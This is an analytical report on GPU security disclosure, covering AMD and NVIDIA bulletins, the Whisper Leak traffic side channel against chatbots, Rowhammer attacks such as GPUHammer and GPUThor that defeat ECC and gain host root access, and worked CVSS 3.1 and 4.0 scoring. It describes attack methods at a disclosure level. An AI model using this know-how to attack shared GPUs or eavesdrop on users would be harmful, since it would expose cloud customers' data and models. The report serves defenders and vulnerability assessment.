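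The research behind AMD-SB-6026, a brief from 10 February 2026, remains unidentified. SecurityWeek reports that the brief concerns timing channels targeting NVIDIA products and that AMD says its own GPUs are unaffected. Vulners' *AMD GPU Timing-Based Side Channels* (2026) gives no CVE or score and doesn't name the research. Several papers could fit the description, including NVBleed. NVIDIA had issued no security advisories in February when SecurityWeek published its article, and it doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the reported channels.

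The only public notice about the report comes from an NVIDIA competitor whose own products are supposedly safe. NVIDIA's customers can't tell which NVIDIA chips the report concerns or whether anyone has fixed them.

AMD-SB-7069, a brief from August 2026, concerns CPUs, but its reasoning could apply equally to a GPU. Some processor instructions repeat an operation, such as copying data, a chosen number of times. AMD (2026) accepts that the number of repetitions can measurably affect timing on all its Zen processors. If that number depends on a secret, an attacker may be able to infer the secret. AMD calls this a variant of known techniques, recommends constant-time code and credits the researchers.

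### Whisper Leak got faster fixes, but not from everyone

Refusals aren't unique to chip makers. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, studied a side channel in online chatbots. An eavesdropper, such as an internet provider, records the encrypted traffic between a user and the chatbot. Encryption hides the words but preserves their size:

encrypted size = original size + a constant.

Most chatbots send each token as soon as the model generates it, so the traffic contains a long series of packet sizes and delays. McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers on these series to recognise questions about the legality of money laundering. They project that for 17 of 28 models, an eavesdropper could find at least 5% of such conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic.

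That projection is probably too confident. The researchers collected up to 10,000 recordings on the chosen topic and 11,716 on other topics, which is nearly an even split. Suppose the classifier found 20% of the target conversations but also wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 others. With one target per 10,000 conversations, it would be right only

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 1) ≈ 17%

of the time, and a test of this size can't rule out such a small error rate. The leak itself is well established, however, since the classifiers did far better than chance on most models.

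McDonald and Bar Or began notifying companies in June 2025. They say they contacted 28 providers, but the 28 models they tested came from only 11, so one of these figures may be wrong. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to fix it, for various reasons, and several never answered despite repeated messages. The researchers waited until November to publish.

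OpenAI and Microsoft add a random amount of text to each message to disguise its size. On one Microsoft-hosted model, this reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% means perfect classification. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining leak probably isn't a practical risk with current techniques. They also tested sending fake messages, which typically doubled or tripled the traffic but left some of the signal.

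These companies could protect users more easily than GPU vendors can because they run the service themselves. OpenAI can change how its servers send text, which protects every user without anyone installing anything. A GPU vendor has to change a driver or chip, then wait for device makers and owners to adopt the change. Microsoft was also unusually close to the report, since both researchers work there and its security team helped notify the other companies.

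Some companies fixed a leak that others declined to fix, although they all faced much the same trade-off. This suggests that whether a leak gets fixed depends on the provider's willingness as well as the difficulty of the repair. The paper doesn't name the companies that declined or never replied, so their customers can't use it to choose a safer service.

### What users lose without an identifier

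Many organisations find flaws with a scanner, a program that compares the software on their machines with a list of known vulnerabilities. A side channel without a CVE is unlikely to be on that list, so a scanner could report no known vulnerabilities on a server where two customers share a GPU under weak isolation.

The identifier also connects information from different places. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-36080 · Google · Android* links Pixnapping's CVE to Google's advisory, the repaired code and entries in the US and Russian vulnerability databases. But it lists only Android as affected, and the GPU channel that made the attack possible has no identifier of its own, so someone searching for flaws in a phone's GPU could miss Pixnapping.

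Administrators usually decide what to repair first by severity, so they have no obvious way to rank a leak without a score. Pixnapping has conflicting ratings, since Google rated it High while Aviatrix lists a CVSS score of 5.5, which is Medium. AMD-SB-6026 has no rating.

The missing entries also distort statistics. Two of the seven notices AMD published on 10 February 2026 had no CVE, while the other five covered more than 50. A count of CVEs from that day would include every driver bug but none of the GPU timing channels. Researchers who used such counts to compare how common different flaws are would underestimate side channels.

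A CVE identifier can be useful even without a patch, because customers can often reduce the risk by giving each user a separate GPU, restricting access to power readings or moving jobs to another server. The identifier for LeftoverLocals also helped customers follow AMD's long series of fixes. Vendors can object that without a patch, security scans will keep reporting a flaw that customers can't fix. This is a fair concern, especially for companies that must show auditors a clean scan.

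If researchers expect a refusal, they also have less reason to keep a leak secret while they wait for the vendor. Song and colleagues published their attack between GPUs in the same server before completing any disclosure to vendors, though they say they plan to contact hardware and cloud companies. They argue that publication helps defenders more than attackers because anyone with access to a GPU can measure the channel, and their paper explains how to reduce it. They also warn that disabling performance counters, a common way to protect GPUs, doesn't stop the attack, but administrators who rely on CVE alerts wouldn't receive that warning.

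## What can a vendor offer when the flaw lies in the memory chips?

This report covers Rowhammer, which is a fault attack and not a side channel, because researchers report it to the same vendor teams under the same kind of embargo. It also shows how that process works when the vendor accepts the finding but can't repair the product. The weakness is in the memory chips, so no driver update removes it. In 2025 NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting memory (ECC), but in August 2026 researchers published an attack that gets past it.

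A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. Each time a program opens a row, cells in the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. The memory refreshes every row at regular intervals to restore its charge, every 32 milliseconds or less on GDDR6, the type in many graphics cards. If a program opens one row often enough between refreshes, bits in the neighbouring rows can flip. Newer chips tend to need fewer accesses for this to happen. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the minimum fell from 139,000 on DDR3, an older computer memory, to 4,800 on LPDDR4, a low-power type.

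ECC stores check bits alongside the data. On the NVIDIA cards in these studies, one check byte seems to cover 16 bytes of data. The GPU can correct one wrong bit in such a block, and it can detect two but not correct them. Three wrong bits can look like a single error somewhere else, in which case the GPU flips a bit that was correct and keeps running.

### Five attacks in about a year

GPUHammer, from the University of Toronto, was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. The team produced only eight bit flips in the four memory banks they tested on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, but one flip could ruin an image classifier. The classifier stored its weights as 16-bit numbers, in which the top bit of the exponent is worth 16. Changing that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by

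2¹⁶ = 65,536,

so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80% to 0.02%. Two of the four flips they tried landed in less important bits and had almost no effect. The attacker had to share the card with the victim, and ECC had to be off.

Three more attacks became public in April 2026. All three altered the GPU's page tables, which keep programs out of each other's memory, and could spread from the GPU to the host computer. Andrew Kwong, a co-author of GDDRHammer, one of the three, described the result as "complete compromise of the machine", according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). GDDRHammer and GeForge reached the host only when its IOMMU was off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of host memory a device can access, and many computers leave it off by default. Positive Technologies' *Rowhammer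 vs. Nvidia GPUs* reports that GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a gaming card.

The third attack, GPUBreach, exploited bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take over the host even with the IOMMU on. Lin and colleagues also used it to copy secret encryption keys and a language model's weights from GPU memory, far more than any timing attack on a GPU has achieved.

In August, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed how to concentrate hammering on the rows that cause bit flips. Earlier attacks had directed much of their hammering at decoy rows, which divert the memory's built-in Rowhammer defence. With ECC off, the new attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four cards, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. At that density, some flips land close enough together to defeat ECC.

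| Attack | Dates | Cards | Most serious result | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Reported 15 January 2025; embargo to 12 August 2025 | RTX A6000 | Model accuracy cut from 80% to 0.02% | ECC |
| GDDRHammer | Public in April 2026 | RTX A6000 | Read and write access to host memory | ECC; the IOMMU protects the host |
| GeForge | Public in April 2026 | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Root (full administrator) access to the host | ECC; the IOMMU protects the host |
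| GPUBreach | Reported 11 November 2025; public in April 2026 | RTX A6000 | Root access with the IOMMU on | ECC |
| GPUThor | Reported 29 April 2026; embargo to 25 August 2026 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Root access with ECC on, shown on the A6000 | No setting stops it completely |

The GPUThor researchers could test the attack with ECC enabled only on their own A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that gave customers no way to turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) incorrectly says the attack gained root access on all four cards with ECC on.

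### How the companies answered

NVIDIA published a Security Notice instead of a full bulletin on 9 July 2025, according to Nussbacher's *Nvidia warns its GPUs* (2025). The GPUHammer paper came out the same month, so by August the embargo covered only the attack code. In its *Security Notice* (2025), NVIDIA said it was responding to customers' questions and called Rowhammer an "industry-wide DRAM issue". That description is fair, since researchers had been flipping bits in ordinary computer memory for a decade, but it gave customers little help in judging their own cards.

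The notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), also said the researchers had shown that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". This was too broad, because GPUHammer had shown only that ECC would stop its own attack, which never flipped two bits in the same row. It also warned that ECC built into newer memory chips could miscorrect data if more than two bits flipped together.

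NVIDIA recommended ECC for workstation and data-centre cards from several generations, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. The advice did not cover the RTX 3060, a gaming card on which the GeForge attack later worked.

AMD published a bulletin on 3 December 2025, almost four months after the embargo on GPUHammer ended. In *GPUHammer* (2025), AMD lists twelve product lines, recommends ECC and thanks the Toronto team for coordinated disclosure. The bulletin gives no CVE identifier or severity score, and it doesn't mention that the experiments used an NVIDIA card or whether anyone has flipped a bit on an AMD one. AMD describes the listed products only as supporting GDDR6, but a reader could assume they are known to be vulnerable.

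The Toronto team also told Amazon, Google and Microsoft about all three of its attacks. Google paid $600 for the GPUBreach report. NVIDIA responded to that report by saying it might update its 2025 notice.

Cloud providers often control the ECC setting. Lin and colleagues found two that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. A customer of the provider in the GPUThor study couldn't have followed NVIDIA's advice.

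### What ECC costs

Providers have obvious reasons to leave ECC off. On the A6000, the check bits share the main memory with the data and take up about 6% of it (roughly 3 of 48 gigabytes), so a model that barely fits on the card may no longer fit once ECC is on. In Lin and colleagues' GPUHammer tests, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%. At a 10% slowdown, an operator with 100 busy cards might need about ten more to do the same work.

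In 2025, the drawbacks of enabling ECC seemed acceptable because it stopped the only known attack. ECC is still worth enabling on a machine that runs other people's code, because it makes GPUThor much slower. On the A6000, the whole attack took 1.1 minutes with ECC off, but four days of preparation and then under two minutes with it on. An administrator who watches the card's error counts has some chance of noticing the attack during those four days.

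ECC also creates a new problem. When the card detects an error it can't correct, it stops every running program and stays unusable until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues triggered one of these errors about once an hour with GPUThor. The Hacker News gives a rate of one every two hours, but that comes from tests on a single memory bank. If each reset takes 0.3 hours, which is typical for a cloud server, the card is out of service for

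0.3 ÷ (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 23%

of the time. Without ECC, the same flips would have corrupted data without necessarily stopping anyone's work. For a company that serves a model from a shared card, crashes are probably the better outcome, since wrong answers could go unnoticed for weeks.

### When the recommended workaround failed

NVIDIA revised its advice in a new notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web, four days before the embargo on GPUThor ended. OSG (2026), which coordinates a pool of shared computers for scientific research, passed the guidance on to its members. In OSG's summary, NVIDIA now says ECC "should not be treated as a complete mitigation by itself". NVIDIA recommends combining ECC with the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing how customers share GPUs. For users who need more assurance, it recommends its data-centre products.

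The IOMMU helps a lot, but it doesn't fully protect the host. In four banks of the A6000 with ECC on, GPUThor caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one that it silently miscorrected. Of the 94, 26 could be used to attack the host, but only with the IOMMU off. The silent error worked even with the IOMMU on, so turning it on cut the number of usable errors from 27 to one. However, four banks are only about 1% of the card's memory, so the rest could contain many more silent errors. One example is too few to estimate how many.

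NVIDIA knew about GPUThor for 114 days before it published the new notice. During that time, customers who had accepted the slowdown from ECC could not have known that researchers had defeated it. The secrecy was defensible because ECC still blocked every published attack, and an early warning might have led others to look for the same weakness. But NVIDIA could have recommended the IOMMU in April without revealing GPUThor, since GDDRHammer and GeForge had already shown why the IOMMU mattered.

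Earlier attacks on ordinary computer memory had also suggested that ECC protection might not last. *GPU Memory Exploits*, the project page for GDDRHammer and GeForge, notes that two of them, ECCploit (2019) and ECC.fail, had already overcome ECC. In 2025, NVIDIA could have presented ECC as protection against known attacks and told customers to expect changes. Operators might then have planned a second layer of defence, or at least kept checking for new advice.

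Users who missed the second notice may still believe that ECC is enough. NVIDIA numbered the new notice 5873 and the 2025 one 5671, and GPUThor has no CVE identifier that would link the two or let a scanner flag the problem. Readers of AMD's bulletin may also think ECC is enough, because AMD says there that ECC will detect corruption and either report or fix it. The bulletin's revision history has only one entry, from before GPUThor. AMD's ECC may work differently from NVIDIA's, but nothing in the bulletin suggests that it would catch three flipped bits.

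Even a careful operator may not know which cards are at risk. OSG's pool has included NVIDIA A10 and RTX 2080 Ti cards, which use GDDR6. NVIDIA doesn't list either model as confirmed vulnerable, and the GPUThor researchers didn't test them. OSG told its members to inventory their cards and deal first with those that many people share.

### What else vendors could change

Driver updates can remove some of the steps between a flipped bit and control of the machine. For example, NVIDIA can fix the driver bugs that GPUBreach exploited, as it can any others. GPUThor reused GPUBreach's method in its silent-error attack, so the driver it tested was evidently still vulnerable.

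NVIDIA could also stop programs sooner after an uncorrectable error. At present they keep running for about 10 milliseconds and can use the corrupted data. The final part of the attack on the host takes less than one millisecond, so halving the delay wouldn't stop it.

The ECC system also has its own side channel. Any user can read the card's count of corrected errors, and a program takes longer to run when the card corrects one, 7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5 in one test. The card doesn't report where it made a correction, so Lin and colleagues used the delay to tell when a flip had occurred. NVIDIA could restrict the counter to administrators, but the delay would remain. Administrators need the counter to spot attacks, although it becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

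Operators can avoid attacks between customers by giving each customer a whole card, but that raises the cost of renting GPUs. It also doesn't protect the host from an untrusted program. The researchers gained root access from such a program with ECC enabled and no second customer on the card.

A lasting repair needs new hardware, such as stronger error correction (ECC) or memory that counts how often each row opens and refreshes neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Some newer products may already be safer. GPUThor reports no flips on the tested cards with HBM (the stacked memory in many data-centre GPUs), GDDR6X or newer GDDR6, but the researchers designed their patterns for one generation of chips, so other patterns might still work. The paper also argues that ECC on the A100, a widely used data-centre GPU with HBM, would miss a triple flip if an attacker could cause one. The Next Web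 goes further and raises the possibility that the attack could take over the A100.

NVIDIA replaces cards that use up their spare memory rows. After an uncorrectable error, the card replaces the damaged row with one of eight spares in the same memory bank. A ninth error in that bank makes the card eligible for return as defective, and the A6000 reached that point within 18 hours of hammering. A replacement of the same model would probably have the same weakness, and dishonest customers could use the policy to get free cards.

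## How does CVSS turn a GPU leak into a number?

A formula combines eight judgements about a flaw into a CVSS 3.1 base score from 0 to 10. LeftoverLocals, the leak of data left in GPU local memory, scores 6.5, or Medium. Red Hat and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) made the same eight judgements about it, and AMD made the same ones about its uncleared global memory. Under version 3.1, a flaw that needs an ordinary account on the machine and harms only confidentiality can't score above 6.5. Under version 4.0, the same leak scores 6.8, but a scorer who takes a different view of whose data the attacker reaches could arrive at 6.0 or 8.2.

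### The eight judgements in version 3.1

FIRST, which owns CVSS, calls each judgement a metric and defines its possible values. Seven of the metrics each supply a constant to the formula. Another metric, Scope, determines which version of the formula applies.

| Metric | What the scorer judges | Values and constants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
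| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62 (0.68 if scope changes), High 0.27 (0.5 if scope changes) |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person must do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or changed |
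| Confidentiality (C) | How serious the disclosure of information is | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How serious unauthorised changes to data are | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can slow or stop the component | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

A "local" attacker can already run programs on the machine, as in most GPU attacks. A "physical" attacker has to touch or handle the device. The attack by Horvath and colleagues, which used an antenna a metre away, fits neither definition well. It doesn't fit "adjacent" either, which in CVSS 3.1 means a nearby position on a network.

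Complexity is Low if the attacker can expect the attack to work every time, and High if it takes measurable preparation or depends on circumstances. Scorers assume that the attacker already knows the target well and that the machine has whatever configuration the attack needs. If a leak occurs only when two customers share a GPU, the scorer assumes that they do, so the base score doesn't reflect how common sharing is.

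Scope changes when a flaw in something under one security authority harms something under another. A security authority is any mechanism that enforces access rules, such as an operating system, a sandbox or firmware. Scorers can easily disagree about whether a GPU leak changes Scope. Two programs that use the same driver are arguably under one authority, but two virtual machines probably aren't.

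For confidentiality, High means the attacker gets everything, or gets only some restricted information whose disclosure has a "direct, serious impact". FIRST's examples of such information are an administrator's password and a web server's private encryption keys. Low means the attacker gets some restricted information without a direct, serious loss, and either can't choose what they get or gets only a limited amount or kind. The definitions don't mention model weights, prompts or training data, so the scorer has to decide which description fits them.

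### Working out LeftoverLocals

Scorers record their judgements in a short string called a vector. The vector for LeftoverLocals describes a local attack (AV:L) of low complexity (AC:L) that needs low privileges (PR:L) and no action by the victim (UI:N). The attack crosses a security boundary (S:C) and causes a high loss of confidentiality (C:H), but no loss of integrity (I:N) or availability (A:N).

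The formula first measures how easy the attack is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
= 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 ≈ 2.01.

It then combines the three kinds of harm into an impact sub-score (ISS):

ISS = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)
= 1 − (0.44 × 1 × 1) = 0.56.

If scope is unchanged, the impact is 6.42 × ISS. For LeftoverLocals scope changes, so the impact is

7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 3.99.

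The last term is negligible here, but it reduces the impact of flaws that do several kinds of serious harm. The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if scope changes:

1.08 × (3.99 + 2.01) ≈ 6.49.

CVSS caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place, which gives 6.5. If a flaw causes no harm, the score is 0 no matter how easy the attack is.

Constants such as 8.22 and 7.52 come from fitting the formula to people's severity judgments, not from physical measurements. A FIRST working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte to adjust the formula until its scores roughly matched those levels. The group accepted errors of up to half a point, so the difference between a 6.5 and a 6.7 means very little.

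### Why the score stops at 6.5

A flaw that requires local access and low privileges and harms only confidentiality can score at most 6.5. LeftoverLocals reaches that maximum because it has the most severe value for everything else: low complexity, no user interaction, changed scope and high confidentiality loss. The High rating starts at 7.0, so a leak of this kind cannot be rated High, even if it exposes a complete private model.

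The working group probably intended LeftoverLocals' combination of metrics to rate below High. FIRST says a combination meant to be High might score as low as 6.6 within the permitted error, and LeftoverLocals scores just below that.

Small changes to the facts can push the score above the ceiling. If the attacker needed no privileges, the score would be 7.1. If instead the attacker could alter a little data as well as read it, the score would be 7.3. A leak that a web page could exploit reliably, with no account but only if the user visited the page, would score 7.4. The ceiling therefore applies mainly to attackers who have an account on a shared machine.

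Scorers could disagree about whether a rented cloud account counts as a privilege. FIRST's definition of Low privileges covers basic user capabilities, which an ordinary cloud customer has. But anyone with a credit card can get an account, so the attacker's only real obstacle may be the price of an hour's rental.

### Changing one judgement at a time

Three of the ratings for LeftoverLocals are debatable. The table shows the score for every combination of those three, assuming local access, low privileges and no user interaction.

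| Confidentiality loss | Attack complexity | Scope changed | Scope unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| High | High | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Low | Low | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Low | High | 2.8 | 2.5 |

Rating the attack complexity High lowers the score from 6.5 to 5.6. Spectre received 5.6 from the same eight ratings. Low seems fair for LeftoverLocals, because an attacker can run the listener repeatedly with little effort, and Sorensen's demonstration collected nearly every token. There is still a case for High, because the listener had to run while the victim was using the model.

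Rating the scope unchanged gives 5.5. A scorer could defend this for two programs run by one user on one laptop, but much less easily for different customers' containers.

Confidentiality affects the score far more than complexity or scope. Changing it from High to Low lowers the score by 2.7 points, while changing complexity lowers it by 0.9 and changing scope by 1.0. The other two ratings combined can't make up the difference, so the confidentiality rating alone can determine whether NVIDIA's plan calls for a bulletin.

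A timing channel is likely to score near the bottom of the table. For Song and colleagues' attack between two GPUs, a scorer would probably choose high complexity because the attack often fails, and low confidentiality loss because the attacker learns only the length of an answer. The score would then be 2.8 or 2.5, depending on scope. If the scorer decided that the length revealed something serious about the user, the score would be 5.6 or 4.7.

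Experts can score the same facts differently. In a review of CVE-2025-31136, which isn't a GPU flaw, NVD disagreed with the submitted score on five of the eight metrics. NVD's analyst thought the leaked information "appears non-critical/sensitive" and chose Low where the submitter had chosen High. The submitted ratings give a score of 6.7, and NVD's give 5.4. The gap would have been wider, but NVD also judged the attack easier and thought it crossed a security boundary, which raised its score.

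### What users can adjust

Version 3.1 has two further sets of metrics that adjust the base score.

Temporal metrics reflect how well developed the attack code is, whether a fix exists and how certain the details are. They multiply the base score by numbers no greater than 1, so they can only lower it. For LeftoverLocals, proof-of-concept code counts as 0.94 and an official fix as 0.95, so on a product with a fix the score is

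6.5 × 0.94 × 0.95 ≈ 5.80,

which rounds up to 5.9.

Environmental metrics let users account for their own systems. One of them, the confidentiality requirement, rates how much a disclosure would harm the organisation. High means the disclosure would probably have a "catastrophic adverse effect" on the organisation or people associated with it, and it multiplies the confidentiality constant by 1.5. Medium, the default, means the effect would probably be serious, and it leaves the constant unchanged. Low means the effect would probably be limited, and it halves the constant.

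Suppose a company's main asset is a private model, and the company sets the requirement to High for LeftoverLocals. The confidentiality constant becomes 1.5 × 0.56 = 0.84. The environmental formula has a slightly different last term, and the impact is now

7.52 × (0.84 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9731 × 0.84 − 0.02)¹³ ≈ 5.93.

The score is therefore

1.08 × (5.93 + 2.01) ≈ 8.57,

or 8.6 after rounding up, well into the High range. With a Low requirement, the same leak scores 4.3.

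This adjustment also changes how the leak ranks against other flaws. FIRST notes that raising the requirement from Medium to High makes no difference when the impact ratings are High, but this holds only when all three are High, because the impact sub-score is then already at its maximum. A driver bug that lets an attacker take over the machine might score 8.8 before and after the adjustment, while the leak goes from 2.3 points below it to 0.2.

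The confidentiality requirement has much less effect on a leak with a low confidentiality rating, raising its score from 3.8 to 4.7 at most. A user who thinks the vendor chose the wrong rating can replace it, since the environmental metrics include a modified version of every base metric. This can also lower a score. An operator who gives every customer a separate machine could set the modified confidentiality loss to None for a leak between customers, which would reduce the score to 0.

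Users have to make these adjustments themselves because NVD assesses only base metrics, although it provides a calculator for the others. An administrator who sorts flaws by published score will find LeftoverLocals at 6.5, whatever data the organisation has on its GPUs.

### What version 4.0 changes

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) sets out version 4.0, which divides some of the old judgements into smaller ones.

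Attack complexity now covers only security defences that the attacker has to get around, such as random placement of data in memory. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that arise from the way a system runs. It is Present if, for example, the attacker may need several attempts to win a race between two operations. Most noisy timing channels would probably be rated Low for attack complexity and Present for attack requirements, because the attacker has no defence to get around but the attack works only under certain conditions.

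CVSS 4.0 replaces the Scope metric with two sets of impact ratings. The scorer rates the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems affected, which CVSS calls "subsequent" systems. A system can be a whole server, a workstation or a service in a container. This should make the scorer's reasoning clearer, but the scorer still has to decide where to draw the boundary between a shared GPU and its customers' systems.

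User interaction has three values instead of two. It is "passive" if the victim visits a page or runs an ordinary program, and "active" if the victim has to take a specific, deliberate step. The maturity of the attack code is the only temporal metric that still affects the score, so a patch no longer lowers it.

The default for the confidentiality requirement is now High. A user can lower it but can't raise it any further.

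FIRST also added six supplemental metrics, which never affect the score. One of them, value density, can be diffuse, as in FIRST's example of a single email program, or concentrated, as in its example of a central email server. A personal laptop would presumably count as diffuse, and a shared GPU server that runs many customers' models as concentrated. A vendor could use this metric to warn that one attack might expose many customers, but anyone who looked only at the score would miss the warning. Other supplemental metrics describe how easily attackers can automate the attack, how much work the response takes and how urgent the vendor considers the vulnerability.

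Version 4.0 replaces the formula with a table. The working group sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 classes and asked experts to compare the classes. The table gives a score for the most severe combination in each class. The other combinations score slightly lower, depending on how far they are from the most severe one.

### LeftoverLocals in version 4.0

The closest CVSS 4.0 equivalent of the original ratings is low attack complexity, no attack requirements, and a high loss of confidentiality in the vulnerable system only. This treats the GPU and the programs on it as one system. The combination falls in class 101200, which has a top score of 7.2 in Debian's *constants4.py*, a software copy of the score table.

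The next step is to work out how far LeftoverLocals is below the top of its class. Debian also distributes a program that carries out the calculation, which goes as follows for this leak:

- The ratings for access, privileges and user interaction are two steps down out of a possible four. The next class down in this group scores 1.9 points less, so the reduction is 2/4 × 1.9 = 0.95.
- The ratings for harm to the vulnerable system are three steps down out of eight. The next class scores 1.5 points less, so the reduction is 3/8 × 1.5 ≈ 0.56.
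- Complexity and attack maturity are at the top of their groups, so both reductions are 0.
- Harm to subsequent systems is already in its lowest class, so the calculation ignores it.

The average of the four reductions is about 0.38, and 7.2 − 0.38 gives 6.8 after rounding to the nearest tenth. AMD's published scores match this method. CVE-2024-36316, a driver flaw with the same access ratings whose single high impact is on availability instead, also scores 6.8.

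The table shows what happens when a scorer changes some of the ratings.

| Change to the ratings | Version 4.0 score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8 |
| The attacker needs no privileges | 6.9 |
| Attack requirements are present | 5.7 |
| The high loss is in a subsequent system instead | 6.0 |
| Both systems suffer a high loss | 8.2 |
| The confidentiality loss is low | 4.8 |
| The loss is low and attack requirements are present | 2.0 |
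| The user's confidentiality requirement is Medium | 5.4 |

The ceiling of 6.5 no longer applies. A leak that harms only confidentiality and requires local access with low privileges can now score High, but only if the scorer finds a high loss in both the vulnerable system and another one. A scorer might argue, for instance, that a leak between virtual machines exposes both the host's GPU and the victim's machine. The same stolen data would score 6.0 if the scorer counted only the victim's machine, and higher than that if the scorer treated everything as one system.

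Switching from version 3.1 to version 4.0 can raise or lower the score of a Low-rated leak considerably. A leak that is easy to exploit and scored 3.8 (Low) under version 3.1 scores 4.8 (Medium) under version 4.0. If NVIDIA adopted version 4.0 and kept its present cut-off, such a leak would qualify for a bulletin. But if the attack worked only under certain conditions, as many timing attacks do, the version 4.0 score would be 2.0, lower than any score in the version 3.1 table above.

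The new default may be the most important change for a company with a valuable private model. Under version 3.1, the company could raise LeftoverLocals from 6.5 to 8.6 by setting its confidentiality requirement to High. Under version 4.0, the score of 6.8 already assumes a High requirement, so this setting can't raise it. The company could still reach 8.2 by adding a high loss in a subsequent system, but it would have to argue where its systems begin and end, even though it only wants to express that its model is valuable.

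### One flaw, two scores

AMD (2026) scored most of the flaws in its February graphics bulletin under both CVSS 3.1 and CVSS 4.0. One of them, CVE-2024-36324, is a driver bug that could let an attacker run code by supplying a specially made pointer. AMD scored it 8.8 under 3.1 and 8.5 under 4.0.

The two scores are close, but their vectors differ on whether the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable system. Under version 3.1, AMD rated the scope as changed, meaning that the harm crossed a security boundary. Under version 4.0, it rated the harm to subsequent systems as None. If AMD had treated the harm as contained in both versions, the scores would have been 7.8 and 8.5. If it had treated the harm as spreading in full in both, they would have been 8.8 and 9.3, and a 9.3 is rated Critical.

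AMD's choices may still be consistent, because a driver and an operating system might be separate security authorities under version 3.1 but parts of the same workstation under version 4.0. Converting an old score by replacing "scope changed" with "high harm to subsequent systems" could therefore give the wrong result.

Another flaw in the bulletin, CVE-2024-36319, involves debugging code that AMD left active in the firmware of its video decoder. It has the same version 3.1 vector as CVE-2024-36324, and so the same score of 8.8, but it scores only 6.3 under version 4.0. AMD rated the harm to the vulnerable system as low and the harm to subsequent systems as high, presumably because the decoder itself holds little of value. Version 4.0 gives much less weight to harm in subsequent systems, so the two flaws' scores differ by 2.2 points under that version.

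Scores can also rise. CVE-2023-20601, a minor flaw that could slow a system down, went from 2.3 to 4.6, which moved it from Low to Medium. Statistics that mix the two versions could show a change in severity when only the scoring method has changed.

FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too, which lets readers find mistakes. For CVE-2023-31323, AMD rated the privileges an attacker needs as low in its version 3.1 vector and as none in its version 4.0 vector.

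### Why a leak between virtual machines scored 4.6

CVE-2026-0427, the shared-register flaw in AMD's GPU firmware, lets the administrator of one virtual machine reach another's data. Cloud customers depend on isolation between virtual machines, yet AMD scored the flaw only 4.6 under CVSS 4.0. AMD rated it as a local attack of low complexity that needs high privileges but no special conditions or action by the victim. It rated the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as low for both the vulnerable system and subsequent systems.

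The high privilege requirement looks like the obvious reason for the low score. It is a questionable rating, because people who rent a virtual machine are normally its administrators, and FIRST reserves High for significant control over the vulnerable system itself. In the same bulletin, AMD chose Low for CVE-2024-36332, which also involves a privileged attacker in a virtual machine. But this choice hardly matters. The flaw's class has a top score of 5.3, and the calculation is

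5.3 − (3/4 × 2.9) ÷ 3 ≈ 4.6.

With low privileges, the fraction would be 2/4 and the score 4.8.

The score is low because AMD rated the impact as low. If AMD had rated the confidentiality loss in the vulnerable system as high and changed nothing else, the score would have been 6.8. A high rating for the subsequent system alone would have given 6.0, and high ratings for both would have given 8.3.

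The three low ratings for subsequent systems don't affect the score, because Low and None fall into the same class there and no lower class exists. The same applies to low ratings for the vulnerable system, as long as at least one of the six impact ratings isn't None. CVE-2023-20601, whose only impact is a low loss of availability on one system, therefore also scores 4.6. FIRST wanted a change in any metric to change the score "where possible", but the table doesn't allow that here.

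Version 3.1 would have given the two flaws different scores. With changed scope and three low impacts, CVE-2026-0427 comes to 5.7, while CVE-2023-20601 scores 2.3. The older formula adds up several small harms and gives extra weight to crossing a security boundary.

AMD may have had good reasons for its low ratings. Registers hold little data at any moment, and the public description doesn't cover what an attacker could find in them. Pustelnik and colleagues recovered text from an NVIDIA GPU's registers, but AMD's shared registers may not hold anything comparable.

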